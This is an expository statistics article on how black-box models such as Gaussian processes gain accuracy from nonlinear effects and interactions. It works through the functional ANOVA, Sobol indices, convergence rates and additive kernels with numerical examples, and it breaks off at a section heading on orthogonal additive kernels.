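# How black-box models gain accuracy from nonlinear effects and interactions, and what this costs in interpretability

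## What additive models, interactions and black-box models are

Much of statistics and machine learning involves predicting an outcome from several measurements, called features. The aim is to use a table of past cases, with their features and outcomes, to find a function that predicts a new case's outcome well from its features. For a bicycle-hire scheme, the features might be temperature, humidity and whether it is a working day, and the outcome might be the number of bikes rented.

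Some of the functions that people fit to such tables are simple enough to read and understand. A black-box model is one whose fitted form is too complex for a person to follow from input to prediction. Examples include Gaussian processes and other kernel methods, which predict a new case from its similarity to past cases; neural networks, which pass the features through layers of simple nonlinear units; and boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees. Black-box models often predict better than simple ones, partly because of effects that would show up in a plot of one feature at a time and partly because of effects that no such plot can show. People who don't distinguish these two kinds of effect soon make mistakes when they argue about accuracy and interpretability.

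### From the linear model to the GAM

The linear model predicts with a weighted sum:

prediction = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp

A linear model gives each feature a single weight. If the weight for temperature is b1, one more degree adds b1 bikes to the prediction, whether the day is cold or hot, a Sunday or a Monday. This assumes that the effect of temperature is linear and does not depend on the other features.

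An additive model drops the straight line and keeps the rest. In place of each weighted feature it has a function of that feature:

prediction = s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2) + … + sp(xp)

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, estimated these functions with scatterplot smoothers, which set a curve's height at each point using nearby cases. They also required every curve to average zero, so that s0 represents the overall mean. Without such a rule, one could add five to one curve, subtract five from another and get the same predictions.

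A sum of curves can take any value, but many outcomes are restricted to a range. A probability, for example, must stay between 0 and 1. A generalized additive model (GAM) therefore sets the sum equal to a transformed version of the expected outcome, g(E[y]) = s0 + s1(x1) + … + sp(xp). The analyst chooses the transformation g, called the link function, before fitting the model. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the usual link is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a sum of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a sum of 2 means 0.88. For counts, the link is usually the logarithm.

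R² and AUC are standard measures of how well any of these models predicts. For numerical outcomes, R² is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the outcome, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. For yes/no outcomes, AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

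### A curve is not an interaction

In the bike-rental example from the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 °C, flatten, and dip slightly around 30 °C. This is a nonlinear effect of one feature, which an additive model can fit but a linear model cannot.

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Another chapter of the same book, *GLM, GAM and more*, fits a linear model to the bike rentals with an extra term for temperature on working days. For each additional degree, the model predicts 74.5 more rentals on a day off but only 40.1 more on a working day, perhaps because commuters ride in any weather. The table below shows the differences in rentals that those weights imply relative to a day off at 0 °C, with every other feature held fixed.

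| | 10 °C | 20 °C | Gain from ten degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day off | 745 | 1,490 | 745 |
| Working day | 1,178 | 1,579 | 401 |

An additive model has to make the two gains equal. A nonlinear temperature effect does not help, because the table has only two temperatures and any curve reduces to two values. The additive model has three free numbers here (a level, a step for temperature and a step for working days), but the table has four cells. If the model matches the first three cells, it predicts 1,923 for the fourth, which is 344 too high. The least-squares fit spreads that error evenly and misses every cell by 86.

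Under the general definition in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), a function F has an interaction between xj and xk if the change in F from changing xj depends on xk. For smooth functions, this means that the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂xj∂xk is not zero everywhere. If it is zero everywhere, F is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on xj and one that doesn't depend on xk. Similarly, a three-feature interaction requires a mixed third derivative that is not zero everywhere, and the same pattern holds for more features. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved.

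Friedman and Popescu also built an artificial dataset with both kinds of effect. It had 5,000 cases and 100 features, of which eight mattered: three only through a joint product, two as an interacting pair, one through a curve and two through straight lines. Their error score compares a model's average absolute error with that of always predicting the median. The score was 0.69 with straight-line terms alone, 0.61 after adding curves and 0.49 after adding interactions. Some of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict. Measured against the noise-free target, the errors were 0.58, 0.43 and 0.18. Curves and interactions each improved accuracy, but because the strong interactions were put in by hand, the size of the gain doesn't indicate what to expect on real data.

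People confuse nonlinear effects and interactions in practice, partly because of how they usually test for an interaction. Researchers add the product x·z to a linear regression and check whether its weight differs from zero. If x has a curved effect and is correlated with z, x·z resembles x². Because the regression has no x² term, x·z can get a nonzero weight by capturing some of the curve, even when x and z don't interact. Simonsohn (2024), in *Interacting With Curves*, found that the test's false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations. He also simulated 300 scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, and reported on the blog Data Colada that the linear model did terribly on them and the GAM did very well.

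Flexible models can make a related error. Friedman and Popescu pointed out that when features are strongly correlated, a tree-based model can reproduce a nonlinear effect of one feature alone by combining it with features correlated with it. Even a very accurate model may then contain sizeable interactions that are absent from the process that produced the data.

Usage also varies between fields. Serrano-Serrat's *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* describes a case in which the same exposure to extreme temperatures harms the health of richer and poorer people equally, but the two groups have different exposures. Many researchers see no interaction in this case, while others do because the average effect differs between the groups. Under the definition above, there is no interaction because a given exposure has the same effect on everyone.

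### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

Readers can misjudge how much interaction a model contains even when they can see its formula. The product x1·x2 of two independent features is pure interaction if both features average zero. If both average 1, the product equals (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1, and when each feature has variance 1, two thirds of the variation in the product comes from the straight-line effects of the individual features. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues pointed out more generally, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), that effects can move freely between a model's main-effect terms and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. They trained GAMs with interactions on several datasets and found that the effects before and after they fixed this division differed widely and sometimes contradicted each other.

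The functional ANOVA settles it. This decomposition writes a function as a constant, plus one term per feature (the main effects), plus one term per pair, per triple and so on. For independent features the terms have explicit formulas:

- f0 = E[f]
- fi(xi) = E[f | xi] − f0
- fij(xi, xj) = E[f | xi, xj] − fi(xi) − fj(xj) − f0

Each higher term is likewise the average prediction given a set of features, minus what its smaller subsets already account for. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the result to Hoeffding (1948) and Stone (1994). If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Dividing each term's variance by this total gives the Sobol indices. The single-feature indices sum to the additive share, the fraction of a model's variance that its main effects account for. This share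 is 1 for an additive model.

Real features are rarely independent, and when they are dependent, the terms overlap and their variances no longer simply add. In 2007, Hooker proposed a weaker requirement, under which each term need only be uncorrelated with functions of smaller subsets of its own features. Ferrere and colleagues use this version. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) adds that finding the right decomposition is hard only when interactions are present; without them, a GAM recovers the main effects.

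Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the usual tool for estimating a main effect from a fitted model. To find the effect of temperature, for example, it sets every day in the dataset to 10 °C, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this at other temperatures gives a curve. When features are independent, each average equals E[f | xi], so the curve is the main effect plus the constant f0. When features are correlated, the method averages over cases that hardly exist, such as people two metres tall who weigh under 50 kg.

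The same averaging works for two features at once, and the resulting surface includes their interaction. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemistry. In the surface for gallium and zirconium, the prediction barely changed with either metal when the other was at its lowest, and changed more strongly as the other rose. A one-feature curve shows only the average of those responses, so it is flat if raising the feature increases half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount.

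### A running example

A small function makes all of this concrete. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2

The function has a straight-line part, a curved part and an interaction. All three average zero, since E[x2²] = 1 and E[x1·x2] = E[x1]·E[x2] = 0. Their variances are equal:

- Var(x1) = 1.
- The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so dividing by √2 gives the curved part a variance of 1.
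- Var(x1·x2) = E[x1²]·E[x2²] = 1.

They are also uncorrelated. The product of x1 and the curved part averages zero because E[x1] = 0, and so does the product of the curved part and the interaction. The product of x1 and the interaction averages zero because E[x1·x1·x2] = E[x1²]·E[x2] = 0. The total variance is therefore 3, each part has a Sobol index of one third, and the additive share is two thirds.

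The partial dependence of f on x1 is a straight line with slope 1, but for a case with a known x2, the slope is 1 + x2. It is 3 when x2 = 2 and zero when x2 = −1. In about 16% of cases, x2 is below −1, so the slope is negative and the plot shows the wrong direction for the effect of x1.

### Interactions depend on the scale

If one factor doubles a quantity and another triples it, the doubling adds more when the quantity has already tripled, so the factors interact. On a logarithmic scale, the factors add log 2 and log 3 regardless of each other, so they no longer interact. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable when some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive.

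In one of their examples, current smokers had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. Adding the excess risks would give 30.9, and multiplying the risks would give 221.3. The observed figure is significantly below the product, but its difference from the sum could be due to chance. The data therefore show no clear interaction on the scale of risk but a strong negative one on the logarithmic scale. Berrington de González and Cox remark that biology seldom determines which scale is right. The scale of risk suited this study because the researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on the absolute number of extra cancers.

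The link function of a GAM raises the same issue. Suppose the baseline log-odds of a disease are −3 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The probability is 5% with neither factor, 27% with one and 73% with both, so the first factor adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 46. The model is additive in log-odds, but its features interact on the probability scale. A claim that a classifier relies on interactions therefore means little unless it specifies the scale. A badly chosen scale can also create spurious interactions. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that regression models tend to produce them when the models' assumptions do not match how the outcome was measured.

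No order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. Berrington de González and Cox cite a large British study in which one type of hormone therapy was associated with 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer among women with a body mass index below 25, and 0.67 times the risk among women at 30 or above. They consider such reversals relatively rare. The running example contains such a reversal because the slope 1 + x2 changes sign, so no choice of link would make it additive.

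### Reading a model and explaining one

*GLM, GAM and more* traces the opacity of machine-learning models to the number of features, their nonlinear effects, and the interactions between them. A GAM makes the nonlinear effects readable by showing each feature's effect as a plot. With ten features, it consists of ten plots and a constant, so anyone can compute its exact prediction by reading one height off each plot, adding the heights and the constant, and inverting the link function. A pairwise GAM adds a limited number of two-feature surfaces. A black-box model with the same ten features may contain 45 pair terms, 120 triple terms and, counting every order, 1,023 terms besides the constant, and its fitted form doesn't list them.

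In that case, people read a post-hoc explanation, a description of the model's behaviour produced after training without changing the model. Examples include partial dependence, SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Ferrere and colleagues regard the functional ANOVA as the common ground between readable additive models and additive explanations of black boxes. One-feature plots of a black box omit interactions that its predictions still depend on, whereas a GAM has no interaction terms.

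## Why an additive model loses accuracy when features interact

A GAM has no terms for the interactions that the process behind the data may contain. Plate (1999) pointed out in *Accuracy Versus Interpretability in Flexible Modeling* that an additive model can't be accurate if the phenomenon isn't additive. When the features are independent and accuracy is measured by squared error, the accuracy lost equals the total variance of the interactions.

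### The extra error of the best additive model

Suppose that the outcome is y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and averages zero whatever the features are. The expected squared error of a model g is then

E[(y − g)²] = σ² + E[(f − g)²]

No model can reduce σ², so the choice of g affects only the second term. The functional ANOVA splits f into A + R, where A is the constant plus the main effects and R is the sum of all the interactions. This gives

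E[(f − g)²] = E[(A − g)²] + E[R²] + 2·E[(A − g)·R]

If g is additive, the last term is zero, because A − g is a constant plus functions of single features, and the interaction terms are uncorrelated with all of these. For a fixed value of xi, the pair term fij averages E[f | xi] − fi(xi) − f0, because fj averages zero and xj is independent of xi. This average is zero by the definition of fi, so fij is uncorrelated with any function of xi and, by the same argument, with any function of xj. It is also independent of every other feature. Higher-order terms are likewise uncorrelated with functions of single features.

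This leaves E[(A − g)²] + E[R²]. Choosing g = A makes the first term zero, and the second does not depend on g. The best additive model therefore keeps the constant and main effects of f unchanged, and its extra error is the variance of R. Since the interaction terms are uncorrelated, this is the sum of their variances.

The argument also covers models with some interactions. For example, a model with all main effects and pair terms has extra error equal to the variance of the terms of order three and above. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) uses this to interpret the variance of a single term. The variance of a pair term is the amount by which the error falls when a model can use the two features jointly instead of only separately.

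The result doesn't hold exactly for a GAM with a log-odds link, because the model adds effects on the log-odds scale, while the analyst usually measures error on a different scale.

### The running example with noise

Adding noise of variance 1 to the running example, f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2, gives the outcome y. Each of the three terms in f has variance 1, so y has variance 4.

| Best model of each kind | Parts of f it captures | Squared error | R² |
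|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Additive | x1 and the curve in x2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Unrestricted | all three | 1 | 0.75 |

The linear model gains no accuracy from x2 because the curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat. A linear model with the product x1·x2 added would also reach an R² of 0.50, since it would capture the interaction but miss the curve. A model with an R² of 0.50 could therefore be missing either the interaction or the curve.

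With independent features, the best additive R² equals the additive share times the best possible R², here 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. Noise therefore shrinks the gap between them. If the noise variance were 9 instead of 1, the best possible R² would be 0.25 and the best additive R² about 0.17. The gap would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.08, although the interaction would be just as strong. A small gap on noisy data is weak evidence that the interactions are small.

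### The same rule can be nearly additive or nearly all interaction

The loss also depends on which feature values are common. For example, an alarm might sound only when two independent conditions both hold, each with probability p. An additive model can then capture a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variation in the alarm. That share is 0.18 if each condition holds 10% of the time, two thirds at 50%, and 0.95 at 90%, so the model misses less of the variation as the conditions become more common, even though the rule stays the same.

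The additive share also depends on the type of rule. For an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two conditions holds, the share is zero at p = 0.5, because knowing one condition alone doesn't change the probability that the alarm sounds. Lengerich and colleagues show that the "both" and "at least one" rules can each be written as this "exactly one" pattern plus main effects. An additive model of either rule keeps only the main effects.

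Interactions can also matter less when many features each have a small effect. *Additive models in high dimensions* considers the function exp(−(x1² + … + xn²)/n), which contains interactions of every order. For independent standard normal features, its additive share is about 0.94 with ten features and 0.99 with a hundred. Each feature changes the prediction so little that the products of these changes add very little.

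### What flexibility costs

Every model so far has been the best possible one of its kind, which an analyst could find only with unlimited data. With finite data, a model that can represent interactions is harder to estimate than an additive one, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of features.

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 cases and divides each feature into ten equal intervals. The analyst can estimate a curve for one feature from about 1,000 cases per interval. A surface over two features has 100 cells, with about 100 cases in each. An unrestricted function of ten features has ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty.

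The same reasoning leads to a formula. A method that estimates f at some point has to rely on cases within a distance h of it in every feature. If f has p derivatives, a suitable local fit has a squared bias proportional to h^(2p), which favours a small h. But the number of cases within reach is proportional to n·h^d, where d is the number of features, so the variance is proportional to 1/(n·h^d), which favours a large one. The two balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2p + d)), and the squared error is then proportional to

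n^(−2p/(2p + d))

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the optimal rate for unrestricted regression. For additive regression, Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, showed that the curves can be estimated at the rate for a single feature, however many features there are:

n^(−2p/(2p + 1))

The table below takes p = 2, which roughly means curves without sudden bends.

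| Model | Squared error falls like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, any number of features | n^(−0.80) | 2.4 times as much | 18 times as much |
| Unrestricted, 2 features | n^(−0.67) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Unrestricted, 10 features | n^(−0.29) | 11 times | about 3,200 times |
| Unrestricted, 20 features | n^(−0.17) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

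A flexible model needs little data when there are two features, but with twenty, an analyst who has 1,000 cases would need a billion to cut the error to a tenth.

Models that limit the order of interactions have rates between those of additive and unrestricted models. Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension*, cite a 1994 result of Stone's that if interactions have order k at most, the exponent in the rate is the one for k features. A model with only main effects and pairwise interactions therefore has the rate in the table's second row, even if there are twenty features. They also note that without this kind of restriction, no method can guarantee that the error goes to zero if the number of features grows as fast as log n.

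These rates describe how fast the error falls, not how large it is. The additive rate still includes a constant that depends on the number of features. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) reports a bound by Kandasamy and Yu that includes the number of features raised to twice the order of the model. For twenty features, that factor is 400 for an additive model and 160,000 for a pairwise one. Actual errors may be much smaller than this upper bound. The unrestricted rates are also worst cases over all functions of a given smoothness, and a method that suits the particular function can do far better.

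### Approximation error against estimation error

The error of a fitted additive model has three parts: noise, approximation error and estimation error. Noise affects every model. Approximation error is the distance between f and the best additive model, which equals the variance of the interactions when the features are independent. Estimation error is the distance between the best additive model and the one fitted to a finite table. More data reduces only the estimation error. *Projection estimation in multiple regression with application to functional ANOVA models* (Huang, 1998) proved that if f doesn't have the form the analyst assumed, the least-squares fit converges to the best approximation of that form. With more data, the R² of an additive fit to the running example will converge to 0.50.

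An unrestricted model has little or no approximation error, but its estimation error can be much larger than an additive model's. Which model predicts better depends on the amount of data. In ordinary least squares, noise adds an estimation error of σ²·k/n, averaged over the cases in the table, where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of cases. Suppose that σ² = 1 and that modeling the interaction of two features as a surface takes another hundred coefficients. Adding the surface removes approximation error equal to the interaction's variance V, but adds estimation error of 100/n, so it improves accuracy only if n is above 100/V.

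In the running example, V = 1, and including the surface improves predictions once there are more than roughly 100 cases. If V were 0.1, it would take about 1,000. If there are ten features and the analyst doesn't know which pairs interact, including all 45 surfaces adds 4,500 coefficients. If the interactions have a total variance of 0.1, the surfaces improve predictions only above about 45,000 cases. With 5,000 cases, the additive model predicts much better, even though it leaves out real interactions. Its error on top of the noise is about 0.12, compared with about 0.92 for the model with all the surfaces.

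Practical methods do better than this count suggests, because they shrink coefficients towards zero or look for the few pairs that matter. This lowers the sample size above which modelling interactions improves accuracy, but below that size the additive model still predicts better. When a GAM matches a black box on a small dataset, the process may be close to additive, or the dataset may be too small for the black box to learn the interactions. Refitting both models on increasing fractions of the data helps to distinguish these cases, because a black box that keeps improving after the GAM has levelled off is probably learning interactions.

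### Correlated features let main effects absorb interactions

The derivation assumed that the features are independent, which made fij average to zero for any fixed xi. If they are correlated, an additive model can recover part of an interaction.

Let x1 and x2 be standard normal with correlation ρ. When ρ is positive, the two features tend to have the same sign, so their product tends to be large when either is far from zero. A U-shaped curve in each feature can imitate this. The best additive approximation to x1·x2 is

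ρ + c·(x1² − 1) + c·(x2² − 1), with c = ρ/(1 + ρ²)

and the variance left over is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²). This is 1 when ρ = 0, 0.45 when ρ = 0.5 and only 0.02 when ρ = 0.9. In the running example with ρ = 0.5, the best additive R² rises to 0.74, against a best possible 0.82. The gap was 0.25 with independent features.

This accuracy depends on the correlation between the features. At ρ = 0.5, the additive model's curve for x1 contains the term 0.4·(x1² − 1), although f has no squared term in x1. If someone then uses the model in a population where the two features are independent, its extra error rises from 0.45 to 1.89, nearly twice that of an additive model fitted to the new population. A model that had learned the product itself would be unaffected.

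Correlation also makes the main effect of x1 ambiguous. For the product x1·x2 at ρ = 0.5, partial dependence gives a flat line, because x2 averages zero over the whole dataset. The conditional average E[f | x1], minus the constant, gives 0.5·(x1² − 1), while the x1 term in the best additive model is 0.4·(x1² − 1). All three would agree if the features were independent.

Requiring every term to average zero also leaves more than one way to split the product into individual effects and an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues rewrite the product as (x1 − α)(x2 − β) plus linear terms, and show that the interaction averages zero whenever αβ = −ρ. At ρ = 0.5, x2 has a slope of +1 if α = 1 and β = −0.5, but a slope of −1 if α = −1 and β = 0.5, even though the predictions are identical.

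### Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA

The standard repair is Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007). In the form that Ferrere and colleagues give, it looks for one function fS for each set S of features, and chooses the functions to minimise

E[(Σ fS(xS) − f(x))²]

under the constraint that E[fS(xS)·g(xT)] = 0 for every smaller set T contained in S and every function g of the features in T. Because the sum includes a term for all the features together, it can match f exactly, and the constraint does the real work. Anything that a curve in x1 or x2 could explain must go into the main effects instead of the pair term. For the product at ρ = 0.5, this gives the two curves with c = 0.4 and leaves an interaction with variance 0.45.

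The variances of the terms still don't add up to the variance of f. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) estimated ordinary Sobol indices for x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with correlated features and got a sum of 1.7. They instead define a term's index as its variance plus its covariances with other terms, divided by the variance of f. These indices sum to 1, but some can be negative, so they can't always be read as shares of the variance.

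The decomposition is unique only if the features are not too strongly dependent. Hooker's theorem, as Ferrere and colleagues state it, assumes that the features fill a box and that their joint density stays between two positive bounds throughout it. Real tables often break this condition because some combinations of correlated features hardly occur. Chastaing and colleagues require only that the joint density is never less than some fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of features were independent. Even this excludes two correlated normal features, because the ratio between the two densities approaches zero for some extreme combinations of values. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under weaker conditions, which cover two normal features with any correlation short of ±1. Roughly,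 no group of features may determine another, and functions of different groups may not be too closely correlated.

With three or more features, Hooker's main effects need not add up to the best additive model. Hooker's constraint makes the interaction of x1 and x2 uncorrelated with functions of x1 and of x2, but the interaction can still be correlated with functions of x3. Suppose a medical table contains height, weight and a separately recorded, slightly inaccurate body mass index. If risk depends on the true index, it depends on an interaction between height and weight, yet an additive model can capture most of this effect with a curve for the recorded index. If the index is instead calculated exactly from height and weight, Il Idrissi and colleagues' conditions fail, and the same effect can count either as an interaction between height and weight or as a main effect of the index.

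## How Gaussian processes and kernel methods represent interactions

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two cases are. Gaussian processes and other kernel methods predict from these scores, and the analyst chooses the form of the kernel before fitting. One form gives an additive model, which can't exceed an R² of 0.50 on the running example however much data it has, while another lets the method learn interactions of every order.

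### Predicting from similarity

For a single feature, the most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²))

Two equal values score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale l sets how quickly it falls. Values one length scale apart score 0.61, and values three length scales apart score 0.01.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before it has any data, it assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero, and that the covariance between the values at x and x′ is k(x, x′). Similar inputs therefore tend to have similar outputs. Given the outcomes of n past cases c1, …, cn, the standard formula for conditional normal distributions yields the distribution of the function at a new input x. The prediction is its mean:

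m(x) = w1·k(x, c1) + … + wn·k(x, cn), with w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between past cases, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and y lists the outcomes.

Suppose one past case has x = 0 and outcome 1, and another has x = 2 and outcome −1. With l = 1 and σ² = 0.1, their weights are 1.04 and −1.04. A new case at x = 0.5 scores 0.88 with the first case and 0.32 with the second, so the prediction is 0.58. At x = 10, both scores are nearly zero, so the prediction is close to the prior mean of zero.

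Kernel ridge regression gives the same formula without using probabilities. It picks the function that minimises the average squared error plus λ times a penalty, where the kernel determines which functions have a large penalty. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) restates a result known since 1970, that the two methods' predictions are identical when λ = σ²/n. The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, but the rest of this section's discussion of interactions applies to both methods.

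### Adding and multiplying kernels

With two features, the analyst can give each its own kernel, k1 and k2, and add them. Every term in the prediction then splits in two:

m(x) = [w1·k1(x1, c11) + … + wn·k1(x1, cn1)] + [w1·k2(x2, c12) + … + wn·k2(x2, cn2)]

where cj1 and cj2 are the two feature values of case j. The first bracket depends only on x1 and the second only on x2, so the model is additive. Binois and Wycoff (2022), in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization*, note that this split makes the model easy to plot and interpret.

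*On Additive Gaussian Processes for Wind Farm Power Prediction* (Brealy, Bull and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of kernels to predict the output of wind turbines from wind speed and the sine and cosine of wind direction. The directional part was highest in southwesterly winds for a turbine on the western edge of the farm, and in easterly winds for one on the eastern edge. This makes sense, because in those winds neither turbine stands in the wake of others. The paper also reports that predicted power rose with wind speed in much the same way in every direction, but this isn't evidence that speed and direction don't interact, because a sum of kernels forces this result on the transformed scale used for power. The paper lists higher-order kernels as a next step.

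If the analyst multiplies the kernels instead, each term becomes wj·k1(x1, cj1)·k2(x2, cj2), which can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2, so the prediction can include an interaction between the two features. Multiplying squared-exponential kernels adds their exponents, so the product over all features is the usual multi-feature squared-exponential kernel, which depends on the distance between two cases.

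Expanding a slightly different product shows how the two constructions fit together:

(1 + k1)(1 + k2) = 1 + k1 + k2 + k1·k2

Adding kernels corresponds to adding independent random functions, so this kernel describes the sum of a constant, a function of each feature and a joint function of both. These terms can represent all three parts of the running example. With more features, the same product contains a term for every possible effect.

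Multiplying kernels works less well as the number of features grows, because two cases must be close on every feature to count as similar. Binois and Wycoff point out that the squared distance between two random points in a unit cube with d features averages d/6. At that distance, a product of kernels with length scale 0.5 gives a similarity score of 0.51 for two features but only 0.001 for twenty, so a typical new case resembles almost none of the past ones. With a sum of kernels, a past case that matches on one feature still helps to estimate that feature's curve.

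Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, demonstrated the difference with a sum of two sine waves, one in each feature. Their training cases covered only a small L-shaped region, but a model with additive terms recovered both waves and correctly predicted a peak far from any training case. This worked only because the function is additive. If the features interacted, the training cases would contain no information about the function's values where both features move away from the L-shaped region.

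### One variance for each order

The kernel that Duvenaud and colleagues proposed lets the data determine how much of each order to use. It starts with a base kernel ki for each feature and groups the products by order:

- first order: σ1² times the sum of all ki
- second order: σ2² times the sum of all products ki·kj of two different features
- order q: σq² times the sum of all products of q different features

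The full kernel is the sum of these. If only σ1² is above zero, the model is additive. If only the last variance is above zero, the model is an ordinary Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. An earlier kernel by Francis Bach multiplied factors of the form 1 + α·ki, which makes the weight of order q equal to α^q. Separate variances remove that restriction, so a model can, for example, use main effects and three-way interactions but hardly any pairwise ones.

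Twenty features have over a million such products, and the model needs their sum for every pair of cases. The Newton-Girard recursion avoids listing them. Write z1, …, zD for the base-kernel values of one pair of cases, s_k for the sum of their k-th powers and e_q for the sum of all products of q different values. Starting from e_0 = 1, the recursion is

e_q = (e_(q−1)·s_1 − e_(q−2)·s_2 + e_(q−3)·s_3 − …)/q

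Take three features with base-kernel values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The power sums are s_1 = 1.5, s_2 = 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.93 and s_3 = 0.125 + 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.645. Then:

- e_1 = 1.5
- e_2 = (1.5·1.5 − 0.93)/2 = 0.66
- e_3 = (0.66·1.5 − 1.5·0.93 + 0.645)/3 = 0.08

Direct multiplication gives the same values, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.66 for the pairs and 0.5·0.8·0.2 = 0.08 for the triple. Adding the constant 1 and the single-feature terms, which sum to 1.5, gives 3.24. This equals 1.5·1.8·1.2, the product of the three factors 1 + zi. The number of steps in the method above grows with the square of the number of features, so twenty features take several hundred multiplications.

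Duvenaud and colleagues chose the variances and length scales that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outcomes after averaging over all functions that the kernel allows. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−½·yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½·log|K + σ²I|

The first term is higher when the outcomes follow the pattern expected under the kernel. The second is lower for kernels that allow many different patterns, so a more flexible kernel has to fit noticeably better to get a higher total than a simpler one.

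### The results from 2011

Duvenaud and colleagues compared their kernel with simpler models on real and simulated data. The table gives the mean squared error over ten train-test splits.

| Dataset | Linear regression | First order only (additive) | Squared-exponential | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bach (synthetic) | 1.031 | 1.259 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| pumadyn-8nh (simulated robot arm) | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
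| concrete (strength) | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.089 |
| servo | 0.523 | 0.281 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| housing | 0.289 | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.102 |

On the bach and pumadyn datasets, replacing straight lines with curves reduced error little or not at all, and nearly all the gain came from interactions. The additive model even did worse than linear regression on bach. Interactions also mattered on concrete, where the model with all orders of interaction had 40% lower error than the additive model. The squared-exponential model had slightly higher error than the additive model there, apparently because its kernel lost as much to estimation error as it gained from interactions.

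Interactions helped less in classification. On the heart data, with about 300 cases, the additive model misclassified 16.8%, the squared-exponential model 20.6% and the model with interactions of all orders 18.5%. Logistic regression did best, at 16.1%. The additive model beat the squared-exponential model on four of the six classification datasets. These results come from too few cases to show that the underlying processes are additive.

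The fitted variances seemed to measure interaction directly. Duvenaud and colleagues interpreted each σq² as the amount of the function's variance due to order q. On the concrete dataset, 70.6% of the total belonged to the first order. On the pumadyn dataset, 99.5% belonged to the eighth, which would mean that the robot arm's behaviour depended on all eight features together in a way that no smaller group could reproduce.

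The reported error rates give a reason to doubt this reading, because an additive model should have failed badly if almost all of the variation had come from interactions. For the liver dataset, third-order terms had 99.7% of the variance, yet the additive model misclassified 29.8% of cases and the model with all orders 30.1%. For pima, sixth-order terms had 96.4%, and the additive model again did slightly better.

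### Why the orders were not identifiable

Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) explained the discrepancy in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*. A product of ordinary base kernels describes a joint function of several features, but that function may also contain main effects and low-order interactions. Many combinations of orders can then produce the same prediction, and the variances don't show which orders the function needs.

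In the 2011 scheme, the product of eight squared-exponential kernels, one per feature and each with a length scale of 3, is purely eighth-order. But when the features are independent standard normals, random functions drawn from this kernel vary mostly through low-order effects. In their functional ANOVA, main effects supply on average 69% of the variance, pairs 25% and all higher-order interactions 6%. The eighth-order interaction supplies about one part in 80 million. With long length scales, a function changes slowly along each feature, so most of its variation comes from moving one or two features at a time.

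Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a known function, x1² − 2·x2 + cos(3·x1)·sin(5·x2). They fitted the 2011 model from nine random starting points and got three different solutions. In one, the pair term had absorbed both main effects, so averaging it over x2 gave a curve shaped like x1², and averaging it over x1 gave a sloping line.

### The orthogonal additive kernel

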